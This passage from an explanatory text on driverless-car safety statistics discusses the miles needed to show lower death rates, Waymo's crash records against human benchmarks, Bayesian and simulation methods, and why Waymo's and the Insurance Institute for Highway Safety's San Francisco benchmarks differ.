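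Kalra and Paddock's formula becomes inaccurate for large improvements. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper published by SAE, criticizes it for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The table compares results from their formula (middle column) with results from the Poisson distribution, which gives exact probabilities for counts of rare events (right-hand column). Both columns assume a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 95% confidence and 80% power.

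| True reduction in deaths | Miles by the RAND formula | Miles by exact calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 215 billion | about 220 billion |
| 20% | 11 billion | 13 billion |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 1.8 billion |
| 80% | 180 million | 580 million |
| 90% | 70 million | 435 million |

The last two entries in the middle column cannot be right, because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock restrict the approximation to cases with more than about 30 expected failures. Their main conclusion still holds after the correction. Nobody can drive enough miles to detect a 5% reduction in the death rate, but a large commercial fleet could detect a reduction of 80% or 90%.

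Claims about less severe crashes need fewer miles because those crashes are more frequent. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and Kalra and Paddock calculate that demonstrating a 20% improvement on that rate would take 161 million miles. They thought even this was impractical for a test fleet of a hundred cars, and concluded that developers could not establish safety through test driving before releasing the technology.

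A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, asks why the fleet should have only a hundred cars. A hundred thousand cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year at the same speed, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is correct, and the contributor points out that Tesla sells over a million cars a year. But miles driven under human supervision can't replace driverless miles, because they measure the human and the machine together, and a company would have to release the technology before it could collect driverless miles on this scale.

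### Waymo's record on serious injuries

By June 2026, Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles had nearly reached Kalra and Paddock's smallest figure. For crashes that seriously injure or kill someone, Waymo reports a rate 95% below its human benchmark, or 55 fewer crashes. The published percentages imply that Waymo had three such crashes, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco, and that human drivers would have had about 58 over the same miles.

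With so few crashes, the interval has to come from the Poisson distribution. Its upper end is the average count at which three or fewer crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time, which is 8.77. Its lower end is the average at which three or more would happen only 2.5% of the time, which is 0.62. Dividing both by 58 gives

0.62/58 = 1% and 8.77/58 = 15%,

so the reduction lies between about 85% and 99%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from Waymo's three crashes. The human benchmark rests on billions of miles, and Waymo shows that adding more of them would hardly change the interval.

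Percentages for single cities are much less certain than they look. Waymo lists a 100% reduction for both Los Angeles and Atlanta because it had no such crash in either. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten, and the same method shows that Waymo's true rate is at most 37% of theirs. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two, so Waymo's true rate there could be almost twice theirs and still produce no crash in so few miles.

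The count of three could also be too low. Waymo includes a crash in this category only if the police report records an incapacitating or fatal injury, and it marks a case as unknown when it cannot obtain the report in time. But a few missed crashes would not change the conclusion. With six crashes instead of three, the reduction would be 90%, with an interval from 77% to 96%. A large error would have to come from the benchmark, which the next section describes.

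### Why the record on deaths is not yet long enough

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for fatal crashes. It says it has not driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference. We can check that claim using data from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, collected police-reported crashes from Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin for the years in which Waymo drove there without drivers, up to the end of 2024, and left out freeways. Human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This is about twice the rate that Kalra and Paddock used, partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts as two involvements. Over 271.3 million miles, human drivers would have had

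271.3 × 4,895/221,992 = 6.0 involvements.

Waymo had no such involvements in the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, but it had driven only 50 million miles by then. Human drivers would have averaged 1.1 over that distance and would have had none about a third of the time, so Waymo's record was weak evidence that it was safer than human drivers.

Two fatal crashes followed before the end of June 2026. In January 2025, a speeding vehicle ran into a line of cars waiting at a traffic light in San Francisco. It hit six vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in one of the others. Shaban, reporting for NBC Bay Area, called it the first fatal collision in the United States to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, ran into the back of an empty Waymo, and another vehicle then hit him and drove off. A Waymo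 spokesperson said the car was yielding to a pedestrian, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, by Reyes Law, a firm that represents crash victims, counts three fatal crashes up to August 2026 and finds no evidence that a Waymo caused any of them. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) describes the third, in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into a Waymo's path. That crash happened after June, in a city that Waymo's comparison doesn't cover.

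Two fatal crashes against six expected at the human rate is a reduction of two-thirds. The 95% interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.22, so Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from 96% below the human rate to 21% above it. Waymo is right that this record doesn't settle whether its cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Without the crash involving a speeding driver in San Francisco, the count would have been one, and the whole interval would have been below the human rate.

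Even a much safer car could easily have failed this test. At this mileage, Waymo's cars would have passed about two times in three if they really had 80% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, and one time in five if they had 50% fewer. Waymo (2026) reports driving more than 4 million miles a week, a pace that would bring it to 450 million miles by spring 2027. The test would then have an 86% chance of detecting an 80% reduction. Detecting a 50% reduction with 80% power would take about 1.1 billion miles, or four more years at that pace.

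Some crashes, such as being hit from behind at a red light, are ones that no driver could avoid. They limit how far even a perfect driver can reduce the crash count, and a smaller reduction takes more miles to detect. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 reports of driverless Waymo crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment, from August 2025 to March 2026, and found that a striking number involved serious mistakes by other drivers. One could count only the crashes that a car causes, but then someone would also have to decide who caused each of the 4,895 human involvements.

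The timing of the test also matters. A company that recalculated the interval every three months and announced success the first time the interval cleared the benchmark would be wrong more than 5% of the time, because each new test is another chance for a false positive. Waymo says it publishes its benchmarks and methods in advance and tests an outcome only after a power analysis indicates that it has enough miles. If it does this, it cannot choose to test when the results happen to look favorable.

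### What prior evidence can add

The problem of showing very low failure rates is older than driverless cars. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered aircraft control software, for which a common target is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the formula at the start of this section, demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion hours of testing without failure. This would take about 340,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000 computers running in parallel. Butler and Finelli also rejected combining several independently written programs as a solution, because the combined failure rate depends on how often the programs fail together, and testing cannot establish that within a feasible time either. The same objection applies to the redundant sensors described in the previous section.

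The target for cars is easier to demonstrate than the one for aircraft. At 25 miles per hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is one death in about 3.7 million hours, or about 270 times the aircraft target rate. A test fleet can't drive enough miles to demonstrate this, but a large taxi service could.

In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini examined the problem with Bayesian statistics in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. In this approach one starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses how plausible each failure rate seems before testing, and updates it with the results. Suppose the prior treats all rates alike. After n miles without failure, the probability of driving another m miles without failure is

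n/(n + m).

When m = n, this probability is one half. After 275 million miles without a death, someone who knew nothing else about the fleet could give only a 50% chance that the next 275 million would also be free of deaths. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that a short test cannot justify confidence in a very low failure rate unless one was nearly that confident before the test.

Engineers usually know something beforehand from component tests, earlier versions of a car or proofs about its rules. This knowledge is hard to express as a complete prior distribution, and small changes in the distribution's shape can alter the result a great deal. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference to driverless cars. The engineer only has to state a partial belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the death rate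 is at most ε". The method then finds the prior that fits this belief and leads to the least favourable conclusion.

If the fleet has had no failures, this worst case is easy to find. Let θ be the engineer's confidence that the rate is at most ε, and p the higher rate that the fleet has to stay below. The least favourable prior puts the probability θ exactly at ε and all the rest just above p, where a clean record is easiest to explain by luck. After n miles without failure, the confidence that the rate is below p is then at least

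θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

If p is the human death rate and ε is a tenth of it, an engineer who starts out 90% sure that the car is ten times as safe as human drivers needs 76 million miles to become 95% sure that it is at least as safe. An engineer who starts out 50% sure needs 300 million miles, more than the 275 million in the classical calculation, and one who starts out 10% sure needs 520 million.

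Strong prior evidence can therefore reduce the miles needed by about 200 million, while weak prior evidence doesn't reduce them at all. A single death can erase this reduction. If a car that is ten times as safe as human drivers has one death, the odds in its favour fall by a factor of ten, and the engineer who began at 90% would then need at least 310 million miles. Once deaths have occurred, the method also needs a lower limit on the car's possible death rate. Without that limit, the worst case would assign the car a rate so low that a death is practically impossible, and the observed death would then count entirely against the engineer's belief.

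The 90% has to come from an argument about the whole car. A proof that the car keeps a safe following distance rules out one kind of crash under stated assumptions, but θ concerns the total death rate, which includes deaths of pedestrians the perception system fails to detect. The proof therefore justifies a higher θ only to the extent that someone can show the remaining kinds of crash are rare. No feasible test could determine whether the engineer should have chosen 70% instead.

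### Near misses and milder crashes

Counting events more frequent than deaths also reduces the miles needed. Suppose human drivers get into a dangerous conflict, in which two vehicles come within a second of colliding, once every 10,000 miles, and one conflict in 10,000 is fatal, which makes one fatal crash per 100 million miles. In 10 million miles, human drivers would have 1,000 conflicts. A driverless fleet that had 500 over the same distance would have half the human conflict rate, with a margin of error of about 9%. Showing the same improvement in deaths would take well over a billion miles.

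The calculation assumes that the driverless car's conflicts are as likely to be fatal as those of human drivers. A car that rarely gets into conflicts but brakes too late in them could have half as many conflicts as human drivers and still cause twice as many deaths. The car from the first section hits every overturned lorry, so it would have no near misses with them.

Waymo's record allows a rough test of this kind of assumption, using milder crashes instead of near misses. In its human benchmark, about 58 of 1,024 injury crashes (5.7%) are serious or fatal. At that rate, Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes would include ten serious ones, but there were three. Predicting serious crashes from injury crashes would therefore have made the cars look less safe than they were. Predicting fatal crashes from serious ones would have erred in the other direction. Among human drivers, about one serious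 crash in ten is fatal, which predicts 0.3 fatal crashes for Waymo's three serious ones. Waymo had two fatal crashes, and its definition implies that both are among those three.

Numbers this small prove little, and the human figures for serious and fatal crashes come from different data sets. Even so, these numbers are a good reason not to read a 95% reduction in serious crashes as a 95% reduction in deaths. Waymo's cars may have eliminated most of the serious crashes that a careful driver can prevent, in which case violent collisions caused by others would make up a larger share of those that remain.

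### Reconstructed crashes

Researchers can also test whether the software would have avoided past crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. In these simulations, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake.

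This method needs no driverless miles. The first result is less impressive than it looks. If a drunk driver caused a crash by speeding through a junction, software in that driver's place would avoid it just by obeying the speed limit. The second result is informative because the software had to respond to a danger it had not created.

Reconstruction assumes that the simulator reproduces what the sensors would have recorded and how the other driver would have reacted to a car that behaved differently. It also says nothing about new kinds of crash. A driverless fleet's death rate is

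(human crashes it fails to avoid) + (crashes that only it would cause).

A collection of human crashes can inform an estimate of the first term. The second never appears in it, however many cases researchers reconstruct.

### Simulation that oversamples danger

A simulator that reproduced ordinary traffic would need as many miles as the road does, since nearly all of them would be uneventful. The remedy is to make dangerous situations more frequent and correct for this afterwards, a technique known as importance sampling. In the notation of the first section, p(x) is the probability of meeting situation x on the road and fail(x) is 1 if the car fails in it. If the simulator generates situations with a different probability q(x), then

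failure rate = average of fail(x) × p(x)/q(x)

over the simulated situations. The ratio p/q reduces the weight of each crash by as much as the simulator exaggerated the frequency of the situation that led to it.

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once per million miles, and the self-driving car crashes in one of every hundred such cases, or once per 100 million miles. A simulator of ordinary traffic would have to cover 10 billion miles to produce a hundred of these crashes. A simulator that generates only dangerous cut-ins would need about 10,000 of them, each lasting a few seconds.

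Real traffic has far too many kinds of danger to list by hand, and most consist of a sequence of small decisions by several drivers. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drivers to find the moments when a hostile manoeuvre is most informative. Almost every moment of ordinary traffic is harmless and would have taught these drivers very little, so the team kept only the critical moments in the training data. They then tested an automated car on real tracks, with virtual traffic fed into its software, and reported that the method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would.

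TeraSim (2025), an open-source traffic simulator from the University of Michigan, uses the same principle for complete driving systems. Its developers connected it to Autoware, an open-source driving system, to find unknown failures and estimate a crash rate. Such an estimate applies to Autoware driving with simulated sensors, on simulated roads and in TeraSim's traffic.

The method also assumes that p(x) is correct. In the example, if drivers really cut in dangerously once every 300,000 miles instead of once every million, the true crash rate is more than three times the estimate, and running more simulations will not reveal the mistake. Recordings of human traffic, which are far easier to collect than driverless miles, can supply p(x) for common manoeuvres, but they help less with events that happen once in 10 million miles. If the simulator contains no overturned lorries, the estimate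 leaves out crashes involving them. Differences between the simulator and the road can also make the estimate wrong. For example, Fremont and colleagues observed different paths when they repeated simulated tests with a real car.

Accelerated simulation is therefore most convincing for comparing two versions of the same software, because errors in p affect both similarly. An absolute claim about deaths requires checking the simulation's predictions against crashes on the road. A fleet of Waymo's size can now provide that check for injuries, but only a very rough one for deaths.

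### Replacing "all inputs" with "most inputs"

The mileage formula also works for a neural network. An engineer who cannot prove a property for every input can draw inputs at random and test each one. If n independent samples all have the property, then with 95% confidence it fails on less than about 3/n of the inputs from the same source. For a network that has to estimate distances, 3,000 correct estimates in a row bound the error rate at one in a thousand. More generally, to show a failure probability below ε with confidence 1 − δ, one needs

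n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε

samples without failure. This is one way to obtain the statistical guarantee that Bensalem and colleagues recommend, and researchers call it probabilistic verification.

The number of samples needed does not depend on the size of the network. The 10-billion-parameter driving model that no complete verifier can handle needs as many as the toy braking network, although each test takes longer to run. Testing also requires only a source of images that show a pedestrian and people to label them, not a formula that defines such images.

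The drawback is that the claim no longer covers every input. If a network fails on one image in a million, a sample of 3,000 images will almost certainly miss the failure, and the guarantee of at most one failure in a thousand will still be correct. This may be acceptable for random events, but it doesn't protect against someone who deliberately looks for the failure, for example by designing a sticker for a road sign. In the competition results above, a verifier found counterexamples to 43 of 45 robustness properties of traffic-sign networks. The same networks could pass a random test of those properties if the counterexamples make up only a tiny part of each input set.

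Conformal prediction gives a similar guarantee without requiring every sample to succeed. In the earlier perception example, the bound was the 950th smallest of 999 errors, and its 95% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. For any one set of 999 images, the true share of errors within the bound will usually be between about 93.6% and 96.4%. Engineers who want 95% confidence that the bound from their own set covers at least 95% of errors can use the largest of 59 errors instead, because the chance that all 59 fall among the smallest 95% of errors is 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5%. This bound is often much looser, since one very large error can determine it.

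Both methods require independent samples from the conditions in which the car will operate. A camera recording ten images a second collects 3 million in about 83 hours, but most will be nearly identical to the images just before and after them. If a car encounters a pedestrian at night in heavy rain once every few thousand miles, collecting 3,000 independent examples takes millions of miles. Other cars, including those with human drivers, can record these images, which makes this evidence much easier to gather than evidence about crash rates. Recordings can only support claims about perception, though, because they don't show what would have happened if the network under test had steered differently.

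## How driverless cars are compared with human drivers

Waymo's 95% reduction in serious crashes depends on an estimate of how many such crashes human drivers would have had over the same miles. Researchers derive these estimates from police records and traffic data, and they must decide which human crashes to count, on which roads, and how to allow for unreported crashes. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety made these decisions differently, and one's estimate of the human crash rate was five times the other's.

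### What goes into a human benchmark

The crash records for driverless cars and for human drivers cover different events. Since 2021, companies that operate automated driving systems have had to report crashes to NHTSA, and until June 2025 this included almost any contact. Teoh and colleagues mention a report of a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. An amendment then set a property damage minimum close to the $1,000 at which drivers in California and Texas must report a crash to the police. Many human drivers don't report crashes even when they should. According to the NHTSA estimates that Waymo uses, the police never learn of 32% of injury crashes and at least 60% of crashes that damage only property.

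A researcher can close this gap from either side. Waymo limits its main comparison to crashes with an injury or a deployed airbag, and raises the human injury rate to allow for missing reports. If the police learn of 68% of injury crashes, then

true rate = reported rate / 0.68,

which raises the benchmark by 47%. The 32% is a national figure without a confidence interval, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ between cities. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries. The insurance institute works from the other side. It leaves the human figures alone and removes driverless crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported.

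Both groups take the number of miles driven from official traffic estimates and leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven little. These estimates are not always reliable. In the San Francisco area, the estimate rose from 8.2 billion miles in 2023 to 10.5 billion in 2024, although the number of vehicles in injury crashes hardly changed. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in the state's reporting.

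Crash rates also vary within a city. Waymo divides each city into small map cells and calculates

benchmark = Σ wᵢ rᵢ,

where rᵢ is the human crash rate in cell i and wᵢ is the share of Waymo's miles in that cell. Suppose human drivers crash 6 times per million miles in the centre of a city and once per million in its suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2. If a taxi fleet does four-fifths of its driving in the centre, its benchmark should be 5, because human drivers would crash that often on its routes. The adjustment cannot account for the time of day, since the official mileage is an annual average.

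Comparing crashes per mile can also mislead, because a collision between two human drivers counts as one crash even though both drivers' miles are in the total. In an example from Waymo, two human drivers each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other, which gives one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles. A driverless car also drives 100 miles and then collides with a car from outside its fleet, which gives one crash per 100 miles. Its rate is twice as high, although it and the two human-driven cars each drove 100 miles and crashed once. Counting crashed vehicles instead gives the human drivers two in 200 miles, the same rate as the driverless car.

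In 2022, police nationwide recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet's rate of crashed vehicles with the national rate of crashes would make the fleet look almost 80% worse than it is.

Waymo leaves out incidents in which its car made no contact, because police records do not list vehicles that touched nothing. It also leaves out crashes in which someone hit a legally parked Waymo. The same rules apply to human drivers, so if either a driverless car or a human driver stops suddenly and makes two other cars collide, the crash does not count against them.

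### Waymo's own comparison

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), published in a peer-reviewed journal, covers Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles. Waymo says its public page applies the same methods to the full 271.3 million miles. Reviewers have therefore checked the methods, but not the data from the later miles, which make up nearly four-fifths of the total. Waymo publishes its case numbers, mileage and benchmark data so that others can repeat the calculation.

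The overall reduction in injury crashes is 82%, but it differs a great deal between types of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
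| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and the driver behind is usually better able to prevent them. Separate figures for pedestrians and cyclists help show whether a good average might hide a shift of risk from people in cars to people outside them. In Waymo's data, injury crashes involving pedestrians fell by more than the average. The insurance institute's sample is too small to confirm this, with one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes. The rate for cyclists could be anywhere from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times that rate.

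Airbag deployment is a measure of crash severity that doesn't depend on whether anyone complained of pain. Waymo's cars were in crashes that deployed an airbag in any vehicle 0.29 times per million miles, against a benchmark of 1.61 for human drivers. An airbag deployed in the Waymo car 0.05 times per million miles, against 1.06 for human drivers.

### Reading crash reports by hand

Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records that companies had sent to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing updates and duplicates left 977 separate incidents. The team then excluded 239 that had happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, and two whose descriptions were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

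For each of these crashes, the three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They based their answers on the kind of impact, the damage and the injuries. If an airbag had deployed, they always answered yes. If someone had complained of pain but left the scene, they judged a police report unlikely. They accepted any answer that two of the three agreed on and discussed the remaining cases.

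They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 of the 736 crashes, or 22%, and counted all of these as reportable. In 64 of the reportable crashes, Waymo's cars were driving without a human driver. They drove about 50 million miles this way, so their rate was 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same four areas. The ratio of the two rates is 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40.

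| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The result for Austin is based on two crashes, so Waymo's true rate there could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. The overall total also combines the areas in different proportions for Waymo and for human drivers. More than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, while people drove almost as much in Los Angeles as in Phoenix. If human drivers had divided their miles as Waymo did, they would have had about 192 crashes over Waymo's distance. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer, so the mix of areas hardly affects the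 overall result.

The institute's researchers are not fully independent of Waymo. Two of them wrote a checklist for such comparisons together with Waymo researchers, and their mileage figures for Waymo come from the company. But they chose their own benchmark and judged the crashes themselves. Their paper is a preprint that they have submitted to a journal.

### Insurance claims

Insurance claims provide evidence that doesn't depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers. According to Waymo, a first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims. A second study, which was still under peer review, covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

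These are liability claims, in which someone seeks compensation from the insurer of the driver who may have been at fault. If another driver hits a Waymo from behind at a red light, Waymo will usually not face a claim. The figures therefore come closer to measuring the crashes that Waymo causes, so it makes sense that the reduction is larger than for crashes regardless of fault. The figures also depend on how people make claims, and claim rates alone don't show whether an injured person finds it easier or harder to claim against a large company than against another driver.

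### Why the two San Francisco benchmarks differ

Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes in San Francisco is 6.71 per million miles, and the institute's is 1.27. Both count crashed vehicles and exclude freeways. Benchmarks for the other cities help explain the gap. The third column of this table removes Waymo's correction for unreported crashes by multiplying its benchmark by 0.68.

| Area | Waymo's benchmark | Without the correction | Institute's benchmark | Remaining ratio |
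|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.0 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 | 1.0 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 | 1.6 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 | 3.6 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction accounts for the whole difference, although other differences between the methods may have cancelled each other out. In San Francisco, the results differ by a factor of 5.3, and the correction accounts for a factor of only 1.47.

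The choice of years explains a little more of the difference. The institute used 2022 to 2024, and its human injury rate fell from 1.40 in 2023 to 1.09 in 2024 because the official mileage rose suddenly. Using only 2022 and 2023 would raise its benchmark from 1.27 to 1.40, a factor of 1.10.

This leaves a factor of about 3.3, which must come mostly from where the driving took place. The institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places around the bay, while Waymo's cars drove mainly in the city of San Francisco during the study. Waymo starts with the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the parts where it drives most. Dense streets have more junctions, pedestrians and parked cars per mile than suburbs, so a much higher human crash rate there is plausible. Waymo publishes human crashes and mileage for each map cell, so a researcher could work out how much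 of the factor comes from the choice of counties and how much from the weighting.

Waymo had a lower rate of injury crashes than both benchmarks. Waymo calculated its own rate in San Francisco as 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 90% below its benchmark. The institute calculated Waymo's rate as 0.31, 76% below its benchmark of 1.27. The institute's rate for Waymo is lower partly because it excluded injuries so slight that an ordinary driver would not have reported the crash. That rate is based on only five crashes, and the uncertainty interval for the 76% reduction runs from 43% to 92%.

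The comparison least favourable to Waymo sets the company's own figure of 0.67, which includes every alleged injury, against the institute's 1.27, which includes only injuries known to the police. Waymo still has 47% fewer injury crashes. This difference in counting is unfair to Waymo, but the result shows that the company's lower crash rate in San Francisco does not depend on how it weights the streets or corrects for missing reports.

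Waymo's benchmark is better for estimating how people would have done on the streets Waymo served. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their area doesn't exactly match Waymo's, but defend it as reasonable because people drive throughout an urban area. The mismatch probably explains why they found only a 35% reduction in all reportable crashes in San Francisco, about half the reduction they found in Phoenix and Los Angeles.

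### Testing the remaining biases

Human-driven cars always carry at least one person, but robotaxis often travel empty. In the institute's sample, 31 of the 64 Waymos had nobody on board. Of the crashes involving an empty Waymo, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with someone on board.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, uses 167 driverless crashes from several companies to estimate how much empty trips lower the injury rate. Someone was injured in 28% of all these crashes and in 44% of those with passengers in the driverless car. If every Waymo car had carried passengers, the company's injury rate might therefore have been about 1.6 times as high, which would reduce its overall advantage over human drivers from 82% to about 72%. The estimate is rough, since trips with passengers may differ from empty trips in route and speed. Waymo points out that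 its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

Newer vehicles protect people better and often brake automatically, so part of Waymo's advantage might come from the car rather than the automated driver. The second Swiss Re study tested this by comparing Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than these newer cars, compared with 88% and 92% fewer than human-driven cars in general. These figures imply that the newer cars had about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general, which is far too little to explain Waymo's results.

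The comparison may favor Waymo because it drives more on slow streets, where a collision is less likely to injure anyone. Nearly half of its reportable crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes (the limit was unknown for another 24%). Nobody publishes human mileage by speed limit, so no one can calculate human crash rates for each limit. Waymo's weighting by location accounts for some of this effect, because slow streets cluster in particular districts, but two roads in the same geographic cell can have different limits. Some other differences probably work against Waymo. For example, 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes, which suggests that it drives more at night, when human crash rates are higher.

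Waymo reports its own mileage, which federal rules do not require it to do. The institute's result would disappear if Waymo had driven about 16 million miles instead of the 50 million it reported. Exaggeration on that scale seems unlikely, particularly since companies also report driverless miles to California's regulator. Human mileage is also uncertain, but even if people had driven 40% more miles than the official estimates, Waymo's crash rate would still be 56% lower than theirs.

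The institute's result depends most on which crashes the researchers judged serious enough to count. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes in the sample, and the researchers excluded 308 as too minor. If they had counted all 372, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate. The two rates would be equal if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 crashes, or 45%.

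Teoh and colleagues checked their judgement against notes of police involvement in the records. They found such notes for 68% of the crashes they had marked "yes", 42% of those marked "maybe" and 16% of those marked "no". They conclude that their method was conservative, because many crashes they counted had no police involvement. But the same percentages imply that the police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 they counted. If the percentages also hold for Waymo's driverless crashes, the police were involved in about 83 of them, not 64. This would reduce Waymo's advantage from 68% to 59%. Police may be more likely to get involved in a minor crash when the car has no driver, in which case 83 is too high.

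Jang used a language model to answer the same question from written criteria. The model answered "yes" or "maybe" for 26.8% of the crashes the institute selected, compared with 21.6% for the researchers. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its advantage would be about 61%. Different judgements therefore change the size of Waymo's advantage by several percentage points but don't reverse it.

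Several biases could also act together. Waymo's overall injury rate is 0.67, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, an advantage of 82%. That advantage falls to about 49% if the correction for unreported human crashes is removed, every Waymo is treated as occupied, and the human rate is reduced by 20% for newer vehicles. Replacing Waymo's benchmark with the institute's as well would reduce it to about 8%. This last step is not a fair test, because it compares every alleged injury in a Waymo crash with police-reported human injuries in areas that include quiet suburbs. It does show that the injury figures alone do not establish a clear advantage when every unfavourable assumption is applied at once.

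The airbag figures are less vulnerable to these assumptions because they include no correction for unreported crashes and don't depend on passengers. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, where the two groups' injury benchmarks agree, Waymo's cars were in 77% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle.

### Objections to the comparison itself

Waymo's crash rate measures the whole service, including the remote staff who can advise the cars in unusual situations. Some critics object that this help means the cars are not really driving alone. Their objection matters for judging what the software can do by itself, but the crash rate stays valid as long as the company keeps providing the help.

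Others object that a low crash rate per mile is no benefit if robotaxis add traffic. Robotaxis drive extra miles to reach passengers, some of whom would otherwise have walked or taken a bus. Teoh and colleagues agree that the added traffic could reduce or even reverse the benefit for the population. Waymo replies that it would have to increase total mileage by more than 80% before crashes increased, which it considers unrealistic. The calculation should start from the miles of human driving that Waymo replaces. At its reported injury rates, Waymo could drive more than five miles for each of those miles before injury crashes increased. But a Waymo trip that replaces a bus ride may not replace any human-driven car, in which case every mile adds some risk.

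Teoh and colleagues argue that a crash rate below the human average does not prove that a driverless service is safe, because that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

### Which kinds of crash driverless cars have

Researchers can compare the share of crashes of each type even when a company doesn't publish its mileage. If a fifth of human crashes involve only one vehicle but only a twentieth of a fleet's crashes do, the fleet has relatively few crashes of that type, though it might still crash more often per mile than human drivers. Jang used this approach in a single-author preprint to include all companies that report to NHTSA.

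The data contained 2,450 crashes involving driverless or supervised cars from 2021 to 2026. For the comparison, Jang used the 828 from 2021 to 2024, because a national sample of police-reported crashes involving human drivers was available for those years. The comparison focused on the driverless cars. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the companies' descriptions and classified each crash by type. Jang repeated the comparison with several definitions of a reportable crash and accepted only the differences that appeared under all of them.

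Two differences passed this test. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless-car crashes than of human crashes, between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large depending on the definition. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, was between 0.23 and 0.46 times the human share. The single-vehicle finding is more secure. When Jang compared the model's answers with coded fields in the reports, the model had found every single-vehicle crash and wrongly added a few others, so correcting its errors would make the difference larger. The finding on turns can't be checked this way because no coded field identifies a turn across another vehicle's path.

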